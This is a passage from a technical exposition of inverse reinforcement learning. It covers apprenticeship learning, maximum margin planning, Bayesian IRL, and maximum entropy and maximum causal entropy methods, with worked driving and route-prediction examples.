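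Starting from always-right, the weights are (6, −6), the optimal policy is always-left, and $\alpha = 120/200 = 0.6$. One update brings the feature counts to exactly (6, 4) and gives the same coin toss.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) recognised the projection algorithm as a case of the Frank-Wolfe method, a general optimisation method from 1956. The feature expectations that mixtures can reach form a solid with flat faces, and each corner belongs to a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. A grid of 25 cells with four actions has more than $10^{15}$ such policies. The algorithm doesn't need to list them, because solving one forward problem finds the corner furthest out in a given direction. Zahavy and colleagues also added "away steps", which take weight off earlier policies that no longer help. With these steps, the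 number of rounds grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ instead of roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$. This version converged clearly faster in their tests on a small grid and a driving simulator.

### How many rounds and demonstrations?

Abbeel and Ng proved that both of their algorithms stop after at most

$$n = O\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2 \varepsilon^2} \log \frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

rounds. In practice, $\mu_E$ is an average over recorded demonstrations. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's value with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to have

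$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. Neither formula contains the number of states, whereas Komanduru and Honorio's guarantee for recovering a reward needed samples in proportion to its square. The states still affect computing time.

The bound on the number of demonstrations is very conservative. The product $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ is the tolerated loss as a share of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most any policy could earn. For a loss of 10%, 15 features and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 19,200 demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, which also had 15 features, used one demonstration.

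If no weighted sum of the features equals the true reward, the extra loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest error that the best weighted sum makes in any state.

### Grids and driving styles

Abbeel and Ng first tested their algorithms on a 128 × 128 grid divided into 64 square regions, with one feature per region. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a positive reward, and 30% of moves failed and went in a random direction. The projection algorithm converged slightly faster than the max-margin one.

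They then varied the number of demonstrations and compared apprenticeship learning with three ways of copying actions. The first repeated what the expert had done in the same cell and moved at random in cells the expert had not visited. The other two applied one rule throughout each region. One always took the expert's most common action there, and the other chose among the four actions as often as the expert had. Apprenticeship learning approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than copying cell by cell needed. The two regional methods never reached that level, because one rule per region is too crude. The test favoured learning a reward, since the features were exactly the ones that generated the true reward.

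The second test used a simulated highway. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the traffic, so avoiding a collision sometimes meant leaving the road. Five features recorded the car's position across the road, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles. After 30 rounds, Abbeel and Ng picked a policy for each style by inspection. The table gives the share of time for three of the styles, first for the demonstrator and then for the learned policy.

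| Style | In collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off the road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right | 0% / 0.01% | 13% / 9% | 20% / 23% | 60% / 60% | 7% / 8% |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 12% / 13% | 6% / 10% | 47% / 32% | 47% / 58% | 0% / 0% |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6% / 5% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

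The learned policies recognisably reproduced every style, although the nasty one spent much less time in the middle lane than its demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng could not score the policies further because nobody had specified a true reward.

They found that the weights generally made intuitive sense. For the nice style, collisions got a negative weight and the right lane got the largest positive one. But they also warned that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. In the nasty style, for example, the demonstrator never left the road on either side, yet the weight was −0.110 for leaving it on the left and −0.006 for leaving it on the right, a nearly twentyfold difference that nothing in the demonstration supports.

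### The right totals from the wrong drives

On the two-lane road, the 60:40 coin toss satisfies the guarantee because its average reward equals the expert's, whatever the reward for each lane. But it stays in one lane for the entire drive, the left lane in 60% of drives and the right lane in 40%, while the expert changes lanes on every drive. If a driver has kept to the left lane so far, the coin-toss model gives a lane change a probability of zero, although this expert is certain to make one.

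The algorithm produces a mixture because it builds its answer from optimal policies. Under any reward that prefers one lane, the optimal policy stays in that lane. The expert's (6, 4) is optimal only if both lanes have the same reward, and then every other way of driving is optimal too. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) describes this as the usual situation, in which no truly optimal policy matches the expert's feature counts but many random policies and mixtures do. A driver who switches lanes at random at suitable rates would also score (6, 4), and would resemble the expert much more than the mixture does.

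An apprentice that drives alone can use any matching policy because they all earn the same reward. In shared autonomy, however, the controller needs its model of the operator to infer the goal. If it has such a coin-toss model for each of two goals, the operator's first lane change has zero probability under both, and the controller cannot update its belief.

Better features reduce the problem. A third feature that counts lane changes would rule out the coin toss, since its drives contain no lane changes. Abbeel and Ng note that a set of features with one for every pair of state and action can express any reward. Matching all of those features would determine how often the apprentice takes each action in each state, and therefore its policy. But the number of demonstrations the bound requires rises with the number of features, and with fewer features the designer has to know in advance which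 of the operator's habits will matter.

### Doing better than the expert

Matching also limits how good the apprentice can be. Suppose an operator's recordings have feature counts of 4.8 for time at the cup and 0.5 for time close to the face, and the arm could achieve 5.5 and 0.2 if it moved all its axes at once. A controller that matches feature counts would still aim for 4.8 and 0.5.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove this ceiling by using something the designer often knows, which is whether each feature is good or bad. They give every feature a sign such that more of it is better, and require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. The apprentice then looks for the mixed policy $\psi$ that does best against the least favourable weights:

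$$v^* = \max_{\psi} \min_{w} \left[ w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \right]$$

This is a zero-sum game between an apprentice who picks the policy and an opponent who picks the weights. Its value $v^*$ is never negative, because the best policy for any given weights does at least as well as the expert, and the order of play does not change the value, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. The value is positive when some policy beats the expert on every feature. The arm beats the expert by 0.7 on one feature and 0.3 on the other, so its lead is at least 0.3 whatever the weights.

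Their algorithm begins with equal weights. In each round it finds the optimal policy for the current weights and compares it with the expert feature by feature. It then shrinks every weight, but shrinks the weights of features on which the policy did well the most, so the features on which it lags gain relative weight. The result is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. The number of rounds grows with $\ln k$, compared with $k \ln k$ for the projection algorithm.

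Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove fast and was indifferent to collisions, hitting 1.1 cars per second. The projection algorithm reproduced that rate, while their algorithm kept the speed and cut collisions to 0.5 per second. A deliberately bad expert drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and kept leaving the road. The projection algorithm copied all of this behavior, while their algorithm drove at medium speed with no collisions. Their algorithm drove the same way without any demonstrations, which suggests that its behavior in the second case depended mostly on the signs of the features and little on the expert.

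If the designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero, and the method goes back to mimicking the expert.

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, solved the same game without the loop. Their unknowns are the numbers $x_{sa}$, the expected discounted number of times that the apprentice takes action $a$ in state $s$. These have to balance, so that the visits to each state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. With $\alpha_s$ as the chance of starting in state $s$ and $R^i_{sa}$ as the value of feature $i$, the program is to maximise $B$ subject to

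$$B \le \sum_{s,a} R^i_{sa}\, x_{sa} - \mu_{E,i} \ \text{ for every feature } i, \qquad \sum_a x_{sa} = \alpha_s + \gamma \sum_{s',a} x_{s'a}\, T(s \mid s', a), \qquad x_{sa} \ge 0$$

In each state, the apprentice's policy takes each action with probability equal to that action's share of the visits, $\pi(a \mid s) = x_{sa} / \sum_{a'} x_{sa'}$. This gives a single policy instead of a mixture, and the same formula converts any mixture into a single policy with the same value. Converting the coin-toss mixture still gives a policy that never changes lanes, because none of the mixture's drives contains a lane change.

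The linear program was much faster. On a 48 × 48 grid with 2,304 features, it took 11 seconds to reach 95% of the expert's value, while the quickest version of the earlier algorithm took nearly 19 minutes. But the linear program produced worse policies than the earlier algorithm when the expert was far from optimal. When the expert cared only about speed and the true weights were drawn at random, the expert earned 8.25 on average, the linear program's policy 8.84 and the earlier algorithm's 9.83. Syed and colleagues suggest that the linear program selects poorly among the many policies that beat such an expert.

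They also point out that an apprentice's policy can be very different from the expert's, which is harmless when only performance matters. For language models, too, performing well is different from predicting what the demonstrator would do. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* considers training on one correct answer to each question. Methods that maximise the likelihood of the demonstrated answers can fail in this setting, while a method similar to Syed and Schapire's learns to answer nearly as well as the demonstrator.

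### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, set out to reproduce the behaviour itself. Their application was route planning for outdoor robots, where a designer can easily draw a good path on a map but has trouble writing the costs that would produce it. Each training example is a map with features such as slope and vegetation, together with a teacher's path $y_i$. The method looks for weights under which the teacher's path beats every other path, and beats very different paths by more. In its simplest form, the problem is to minimise

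$$\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + \frac{C}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \zeta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot f_i(y_i) + \zeta_i \ge \max_{y} \left[ w \cdot f_i(y) + L_i(y) \right]$$

The vector $f_i(y)$ contains the feature totals along path $y$. The loss $L_i(y)$ measures how far $y$ departs from the teacher's path, for instance by counting the cells it visits that the teacher did not. The slack $\zeta_i$ allows constraint violations, with a penalty set by $C$.

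Ratliff and colleagues solve this by repeated planning. They add the loss to the current reward, which makes wrong paths look more attractive than they are, and run an ordinary route planner. They then raise the weight of each feature that the teacher's path has more of than the planner's path, and lower the weight of each feature it has less of. The method works with any fast planner, and the examples can come from many maps with different destinations.

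In one test, the planner learned from a single path along a road in a satellite image to follow roads in a different part of the image. Trained instead on a single path through trees, it learned to stay hidden. The method was also compared, on laser data from a helicopter, with a classifier that predicted the teacher's next move. The classifier was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its errors added up to paths that matched the teacher's badly. Costs that a trainer had labelled by hand, region by region, also gave clearly worse routes than the method did.

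Maximum margin planning does poorly when the teacher's behaviour is not optimal for any reward. On the two-lane road, no weights make (6, 4) beat both (10, 0) and (0, 10), because it lies between them, so the margin constraints can only be met with slack. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) reports that such behaviour is quite common when the demonstrator is imperfect or the model leaves out part of what the person responds to.

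The method also returns a single best path and no probabilities for the others. Ziebart and colleagues trained it on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and tested it on 7,403 further trips, given the start and destination of each. Its predicted routes covered 75.3% of the distance the drivers travelled, compared with 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The prediction matched at least 90% of the driver's route in fewer than half of the trips. Inferring a destination requires knowing how likely each of the other routes was. The maximum entropy approach supplies those probabilities by choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the feature counts.

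## Maximum entropy over paths and the imperfect demonstrator

People miss turnings and push joysticks the wrong way, and a model that allows only optimal actions cannot explain these mistakes. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, lists other reasons why behaviour looks random to an observer. The person may know something the observer does not, their choices may vary for no reason, and chance may affect the outcome of an action. A usable model therefore has to give every action some probability, with lower probabilities for worse actions.

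### Noisy rationality and Bayesian inference

The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational. They choose better options more often than worse ones, with probability exponential in the options' value:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*_R(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q^*_R$ is the optimal action-value under the reward $R$, and $\alpha$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action. In the earlier line of cells, pushing right was worth 8.10 to an operator who wanted the cup, and pushing left was worth 6.56. That operator pushes right 50% of the time if $\alpha$ is 0, 82% if it is 1 and 99% if it is 3. In this model, mistakes that lose a lot of value are rarer than mistakes that lose little.

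Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), used this formula to infer a probability distribution over rewards. They start with a prior $P(R)$, which expresses how plausible each reward is before any observation. They assume that the person's policy stays the same over time, so the probabilities of the recorded actions $(s_i, a_i)$ can be multiplied together. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior:

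$$P(R \mid \text{recordings}) \propto P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

This solves the problem of rare slips. In the two-state example, under Ng and Russell's condition, a single departure from the cup meant that both states had the same reward. Suppose instead that the person makes 100 decisions at the cup, staying 99 times and leaving once. The likelihood is highest when leaving has a probability of 1%, which requires $\alpha\gamma(R_2 - R_1) = \ln 99 \approx 4.6$, so the cup still has a clearly higher reward. But the recordings determine only the product of $\alpha$ and the difference in rewards, so the designer has to choose a value for one of them.

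The prior can express what the designer knows about the task. For a task with a few goal states, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that puts most of its weight on very low and very high rewards. They also show that if the person's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's linear program returns the peak of the posterior under a Laplace prior, which favours rewards near zero in the same way as the program's penalty on absolute rewards. They prefer the posterior's mean to its peak because the posterior typically has several peaks, and they prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward has the smallest expected loss under the posterior.

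"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on randomly generated decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states. It used two imperfect simulated demonstrators, one that had not finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The posterior mean was closer to the true reward than the estimate from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the policy derived from it lost less value.

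The method takes a lot of computation because the posterior mean has no simple formula. Ramachandran and Amir estimate it by a random walk through the space of rewards, which has one dimension per state. At each step the algorithm proposes a small change to the reward and accepts or rejects it by comparing posterior probabilities. That comparison needs the optimal action-values for the new reward, which requires solving the forward problem. The algorithm saves work by keeping the current optimal policy and repairing it only when the new reward makes another action better. Even so, their bound on the number of steps grows with the square of the number of states. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) wrote that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian methods only in relatively simple environments, such as small, discrete decision processes.

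### Deriving a distribution over paths

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that a model match the person's feature counts, but assigned probabilities to complete paths instead of single actions. Many distributions over paths match the same counts, so Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one path is certain and highest when all paths are equally likely.

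Suppose that every action has a certain outcome. Let $f(\tau)$ be the feature totals along path $\tau$, without discounting, and let $\mu_E$ be the average totals in the recordings. The problem is

$$\max_P \; -\sum_\tau P(\tau) \log P(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) = \mu_E, \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1$$

The standard way to solve it is to attach a multiplier to each constraint, $w$ for the features and $\lambda$ for the total probability, and add the constraints to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

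$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + w \cdot f(\tau) + \lambda = 0$$

The logarithm of a path's probability is therefore $w \cdot f(\tau)$ plus a constant, and the constant has to make the probabilities sum to 1:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau} e^{w \cdot f(\tau)}$$

The multipliers $w$ are the reward weights, and $w \cdot f(\tau)$ is the total reward of the path. The sum $Z(w)$ is the partition function. Paths with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and each additional unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

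For example, suppose three routes have rewards of −1, −1 and −2. Their exponentials are 0.368, 0.368 and 0.135, and dividing each by their sum, 0.871, gives probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. If all three rewards were five times as large, the probability of the worst route would fall to 0.003. Larger weights therefore represent a more consistent person, so this model needs no separate $\alpha$.

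It remains to find the weights. The distribution with the highest entropy is also the member of this exponential family that gives the recordings the highest likelihood. The average log-likelihood of the recorded paths and its gradient are

$$L(w) = w \cdot \mu_E - \log Z(w), \qquad \nabla L(w) = \mu_E - \sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau)$$

The gradient is the observed feature counts minus the expected counts under the model. If drivers use more motorway than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up.

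Suppose the three routes have lengths of 1, 1 and 2, and length is the only feature. The model just calculated has a weight of −1 and an expected length of 1.16. If the person took the long route on 30 of 100 trips, the observed average is 1.30. The gradient is 0.14, so the weight should rise. It settles at about −0.15, where the long route has a probability of 30%.

The log-likelihood has no local peaks below its global maximum, so the search cannot stop at one. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the likelihood of the action-by-action model Ramachandran and Amir used can have such peaks. When the gradient is zero, the model's expected feature counts match the demonstrator's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal reward applies.

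### Computing the gradient with two passes

The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so no computer can list them all for a real road network. Dynamic programming avoids the list. A backward pass computes, for each state $s$, the sum $Z(s)$ of the exponentiated rewards of all paths from there to the destination. It starts with 1 at the destination and works outwards. If action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s_a$,

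$$Z(s) = \sum_a e^{R(s,a)} Z(s_a), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{R(s,a)} Z(s_a)}{Z(s)}$$

The second formula gives each action's probability as its share of the sum. A forward pass starts with one visit at the origin and divides the visits at each state among its actions according to these probabilities. Multiplying the expected visits by the features gives the expected feature counts, which are used to compute the gradient. On a network with loops, each pass repeats until its values converge.

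A driver can go from A to B by three equally good routes, each made up of two roads with a reward of −1 per road. Two of the routes share their first road and then split at a fork, while the third goes through a different junction.

| Place | Backward pass: $Z$ | Forward pass: expected visits |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 |
| the fork | $2e^{-1} = 0.736$ | 2/3 |
| the junction on the third route | $e^{-1} = 0.368$ | 1/3 |
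| A | $3e^{-2} = 0.406$ | 1 |

The driver takes the shared road with probability 2/3, because two of the three routes begin with it and each route has probability 1/3.

An action-by-action model gives a different answer. At A, the best routes along the two roads are equally good, so each road gets a probability of 0.5. The two routes that separate at the fork then get 0.25 each, while the third route has 0.5. If all three routes enter B by different roads, the same model gives each of them 1/3 on the way back. Ziebart and colleagues call this effect label bias, a term from work on labelling sequences. A route through many junctions loses probability at each one, so the route with the highest reward may not be the most probable.

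The difference comes from how each model values what follows an action. The action-by-action model counts only the best continuation, while the path model adds up all of them. Taking logarithms makes the comparison clearer. With $V(s) = \log Z(s)$, the backward pass becomes

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{R(s,a) + V(s_a)}$$

This is the standard optimal value calculation with the maximum replaced by the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. $V$ is the soft value of the state. Programs normally work with $V$ rather than $Z$, because $Z$ becomes too small or too large to store accurately.

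The partition function can be infinite if paths can contain loops. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) explains that two effects compete, because longer paths are individually less probable but more numerous. If every junction on a very large map has three onward roads, each with a reward of −1, another step multiplies the number of paths by 3 and the weight of each by 0.37. Their total weight then grows by about 10% per step, and the sum never converges. At a reward of −1.2, the total weight shrinks by about 10% per step, so the sum converges. The Google Maps team saw training become unstable when rewards approached zero and managed this by choosing starting values and learning rates carefully.

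In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) found that the passes published in 2008 compute the expected counts only approximately, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. They wrote an exact version that also handles recordings of different lengths. On a 16-cell grid of slippery ice with 50 demonstrations, the policy for the reward learned by their version lost 55 units of value, summed over all states, compared with 634 for the 2008 algorithm.

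### Predicting the routes of taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested the path model on data from the 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers mentioned earlier. GPS receivers had recorded more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of their driving over 12 weeks. After matching the recordings to a map, the researchers split them into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the others.

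The road network had more than 300,000 states, one per road segment, and 900,000 actions, one per move from a segment to the next. A path's 22 features were the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed level and on each number of lanes, plus the number of turns of each kind. Each destination was a state where costs stopped accumulating. The researchers used one set of weights for all destinations because they assumed that a driver's dislike of left turns, for example, does not depend on where the driver is going.

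The researchers compared the maximum entropy model with the fastest route, maximum margin planning and the action-by-action model. They scored two routes from the action-by-action model: its most probable route and the route with the lowest learned cost.

| Model | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | none |
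| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | none |
| Action by action, most probable route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Action by action, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | none |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The path model's lead was statistically significant on every measure. But most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning the drivers' costs, which the action-by-action model also did. Switching to probabilities over paths increased shared distance by about one percentage point. The gain in log probability matters more for inferring goals. If the logarithms are natural, the path model typically gave a driver's actual route nearly three times the probability that the action-by-action model did. The paper is inconsistent about whether this score is for the training trips or the test trips.

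To save time, the researchers compared each recorded route only with a smaller set of reasonably good ones. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes this as re-ranking a few candidates, and rejects it for Google's purposes because the route a person took is often not among them. The restriction may have helped in Pittsburgh. When Snoswell and colleagues tested the 2008 algorithm without the restriction on taxi trips in Porto, Portugal, its predictions were far worse than choosing the shortest route, while those of their exact version were better.

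*Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion study by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, added context such as the time of day, accidents and congestion. According to their later summary, this raised the shared distance to 82.6%, and the predicted route matched at least 90% of the driver's route on 61.0% of trips. Models that learned how often drivers made each turn, given their destination, reached only about 62% and 30% on the same measures. These models did worse than predicting the fastest route, probably because a few thousand trips contain few or no examples of most combinations of junction and destination.

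Google's much larger study found less difference between the path and action-by-action models. Its global model had 200 million states and trained on 110 million trips, but the comparison of methods used nine metropolitan areas. With the most flexible type of reward, the best route under the path model matched the driver's route exactly on 50.1% of trips, compared with 49.9% for the action-by-action model and 46.8% for maximum margin planning. For mopeds and scooters, the action-by-action model did slightly better than the path model, at 55.5% to 54.9%. Label bias therefore seems to do little harm when the aim is to recommend a single route.

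### What the entropy principle justifies

Maximum entropy is used because it adds no preferences beyond those in the feature counts. In the example with routes of length 1, 1 and 2, probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16 give an expected length of 1.16. Probabilities of 0.84, 0 and 0.16 give the same expected length, but they also imply that the person never uses one of the two equally short routes, and the average length provides no evidence for that. The first distribution is chosen because its entropy is higher, at 1.02 compared with 0.43.

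Maximum entropy also gives a guarantee about prediction. Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities to paths and incurs a log loss of $-\log P(\tau)$ when the person takes path $\tau$. An adversary chooses the person's true distribution from all those with the observed feature counts. Gleave and Toyer note that the maximum entropy distribution minimises the expected loss in this worst case. This is because the path model's log loss is $\log Z - w \cdot f(\tau)$, and its average depends only on the average feature counts, which the adversary cannot change. In the example, the expected loss is 1.02 whatever the adversary does. A forecaster who chose probabilities of 0.84, 0 and 0.16 would incur an infinite loss if the person ever took the second route.

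This property also solves the zero-probability problem of the coin-toss model on the two-lane road. Suppose drives last ten steps, with an average of six in the left lane. The maximum entropy model gives the left lane a probability of 0.6 at every step, so every sequence of lanes is possible and the controller still has a usable prediction after a lane change. But the model also predicts lane changes on 48% of steps, more than most drivers make. To learn a realistic rate, it needs a feature that counts lane changes.

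None of this shows that people choose paths with probability exponential in reward. The guarantee covers the worst case, and a model that describes people more accurately could predict them better. The result also depends on what counts as a separate path. If the two routes that share their first road differ only in which side of a small square they pass, a driver may see them as one route. The action-by-action model's 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 would then be the better prediction. The entropy principle gives no way to tell which way of counting matches the driver's.

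The best method in the Google study counted all paths for the next ten steps and only the best path after that. The researchers suggest that people may plan similarly, considering many nearby options and approximating the rest. The evidence for this is weak, because the method's exact-match rate for drivers was only 0.2 percentage points above the path model's.

The derivation above also assumed that actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, Gleave and Toyer show that maximising the entropy of whole paths favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky results, because that entropy includes the randomness of the world as well as of the person's choices.

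## Maximum causal entropy when outcomes are uncertain

The path model assigns a probability to a whole trip, including the outcomes of the driver's actions. This works on a road network because a driver who turns left always ends up on the road to the left. When an action has several possible outcomes, the person chooses only the action, and the outcome depends on chance. Maximum causal entropy still selects the most uncertain model that matches the feature counts, but it measures only the uncertainty in the person's choices.

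### A shortcut that depends on luck

Gleave and Toyer show the fault in the path model with an example simplified from Ziebart's 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. A safe route passes through one intermediate state and always reaches a goal worth 1. A shortcut reaches the same goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The expected reward is 1 for the safe route and $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-100) = -49.5$ for the shortcut, so a sensible person almost never takes the shortcut.

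The simplest way to extend the path model to this case is to multiply each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of its transitions. Without discounting, the three paths then have these probabilities:

| Path | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route | $1 \times e^{1} = 2.72$ | 0.67 |
| Shortcut, lucky | $0.5 \times e^{1} = 1.36$ | 0.33 |
| Shortcut, unlucky | $0.5 \times e^{-100} \approx 2 \times 10^{-44}$ | about $5 \times 10^{-45}$ |

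According to this model, the person takes the shortcut on a third of trips and almost never lands in the bad state. This is impossible because the shortcut fails half the time, so anyone who took it that often would land in the bad state on one trip in six.

The path model treats luck as something the agent can choose, subject to a penalty. On a logarithmic scale, the lucky shortcut scores $1 + \log 0.5 = 0.31$, so the penalty is 0.69, however bad the other outcome is. Changing that outcome's reward from −100 to −1,000,000 would leave the shortcut's probability at one third. If the lucky outcome had a reward of 5 instead of 1, the model would give it a probability of 96%, although no behaviour can bring it about more than half the time.

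Maximum causal entropy averages over the outcomes of each action before it compares the actions. The safe route is worth 1 and the shortcut −49.5, so

$$P(\text{shortcut}) = \frac{e^{-49.5}}{e^{1} + e^{-49.5}} \approx e^{-50.5} \approx 10^{-22}$$

### Counting only the uncertainty in the choices

Causal entropy is the summed uncertainty of each action given only what the agent knew when it acted. In a Markov decision process, it is

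$$H(A \,\|\, S) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[-\sum_{t} \gamma^t \log \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The double bar distinguishes it from ordinary conditional entropy, $H(A \mid S)$, which measures how uncertain the actions are to someone who has seen the entire sequence of states, including those that came after each action. The path entropy that the 2008 method maximised adds the randomness of the world:

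$$\text{path entropy} = \text{causal entropy} + \text{entropy of the state transitions}$$

The example shows how the three differ. Suppose a person takes the shortcut with probability $p$, and let $h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ be the entropy of that choice.

| Measure | Value in the example | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Causal entropy | $h(p)$ | $p = 1/2$ |
| Path entropy | $h(p) + p \log 2$ | $p = 2/3$ |
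| Conditional entropy | 0 | the same for every $p$ |

With no information about the person, maximising causal entropy makes the two actions equally likely. Maximising path entropy makes the shortcut more likely only because its outcome is uncertain, an effect that *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy". Conditional entropy is useless here because the sequence of states always reveals which action the person took.

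Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the path model's risk-seeking to this extra entropy. But the extra entropy has little effect in the example, where adding a bonus of $\log 2$ to the shortcut's value of −49.5 only doubles a probability of $10^{-22}$. The probability of one third arises because the model treats outcomes, as well as actions, as things to be chosen. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) makes the general point that the best distribution over paths may not split into a policy multiplied by the true transition probabilities.

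In its most general form, causal entropy lets an action depend on the whole history up to that point. *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Heim, 2019) gives the example of ships that pass through a narrow channel on their way to a port. Ships from the east then go round the north-east side of an island, and those from the west go round the north-west side. A model that uses a ship's history predicts its turn, while one that uses only its current position gives each side a 50% probability. The usual algorithm uses only the current state, so the designer has to put anything the person bases their actions on, including their goal, into the state.

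### From feature matching to soft values

The derivation starts from the same requirement as before, that the model's feature expectations equal the demonstrator's, $\mu_E$. The features $\phi(s,a)$ can now depend on the action as well as the state. For a task with a fixed number of steps, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} \; H(A \,\|\, S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t, a_t)\right] = \mu_E$$

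with the probabilities of the actions in each state summing to 1. Attaching a vector of multipliers $w$ to the feature constraint and collecting terms gives the Lagrangian:

$$\Lambda(\pi, w) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big( w \cdot \phi(s_t, a_t) - \log \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t) \big)\right] - w \cdot \mu_E$$

For fixed $w$, the last term is a constant. The rest is the expected return of an agent that receives a reward of $w \cdot \phi(s,a)$ plus a bonus for being unpredictable. The multipliers therefore act as reward weights, although the original problem had no reward.

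The best policy for given weights follows by working backwards. At the last step, the agent in state $s$ maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\big( w \cdot \phi(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s) \big)$$

As in the derivation for paths, setting the derivative to zero makes the probability of each action proportional to $e^{w \cdot \phi(s,a)}$. Substituting these probabilities back in gives the maximum, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, which is the soft value $V(s)$.

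One step earlier, an action brings its immediate reward and also leads to a state with a known soft value. The agent faces the same problem with a larger quantity in place of $w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. Repeating the argument gives the soft Bellman equations:

$$Q_t(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s'), \qquad V_t(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)}$$

with $V = 0$ after the last step. The policy is

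$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp\big( Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s) \big)$$

Maximum causal entropy applies the soft maximum only to actions, which the person controls, and takes an ordinary expectation over outcomes. The extended path model instead uses $\log \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{V(s')}$ for the outcomes, and because of the exponential, one good outcome can outweigh all the bad ones.

The weights still have to satisfy the feature constraint. With the best policy inserted and a single starting state $s_0$, the Lagrangian becomes the dual function

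$$g(w) = V_0(s_0) - w \cdot \mu_E$$

The right weights minimise $g$. Its gradient is the model's feature expectations minus the demonstrator's, so each step of the search moves the weights in the opposite direction:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big(\mu_E - \mu(\pi_w)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The complete algorithm is as follows.

1. Average the discounted feature totals over the recordings to get $\mu_E$, and choose starting weights.
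2. Work backwards from the last step with the soft Bellman equations to get $Q$, $V$ and the policy. This is soft value iteration.
3. Work forwards from the starting state, multiplying by the policy and the transition probabilities, to get the probability of each state and action at each step.
4. Multiply these probabilities by the discounts and features, and add them up to get $\mu(\pi_w)$.
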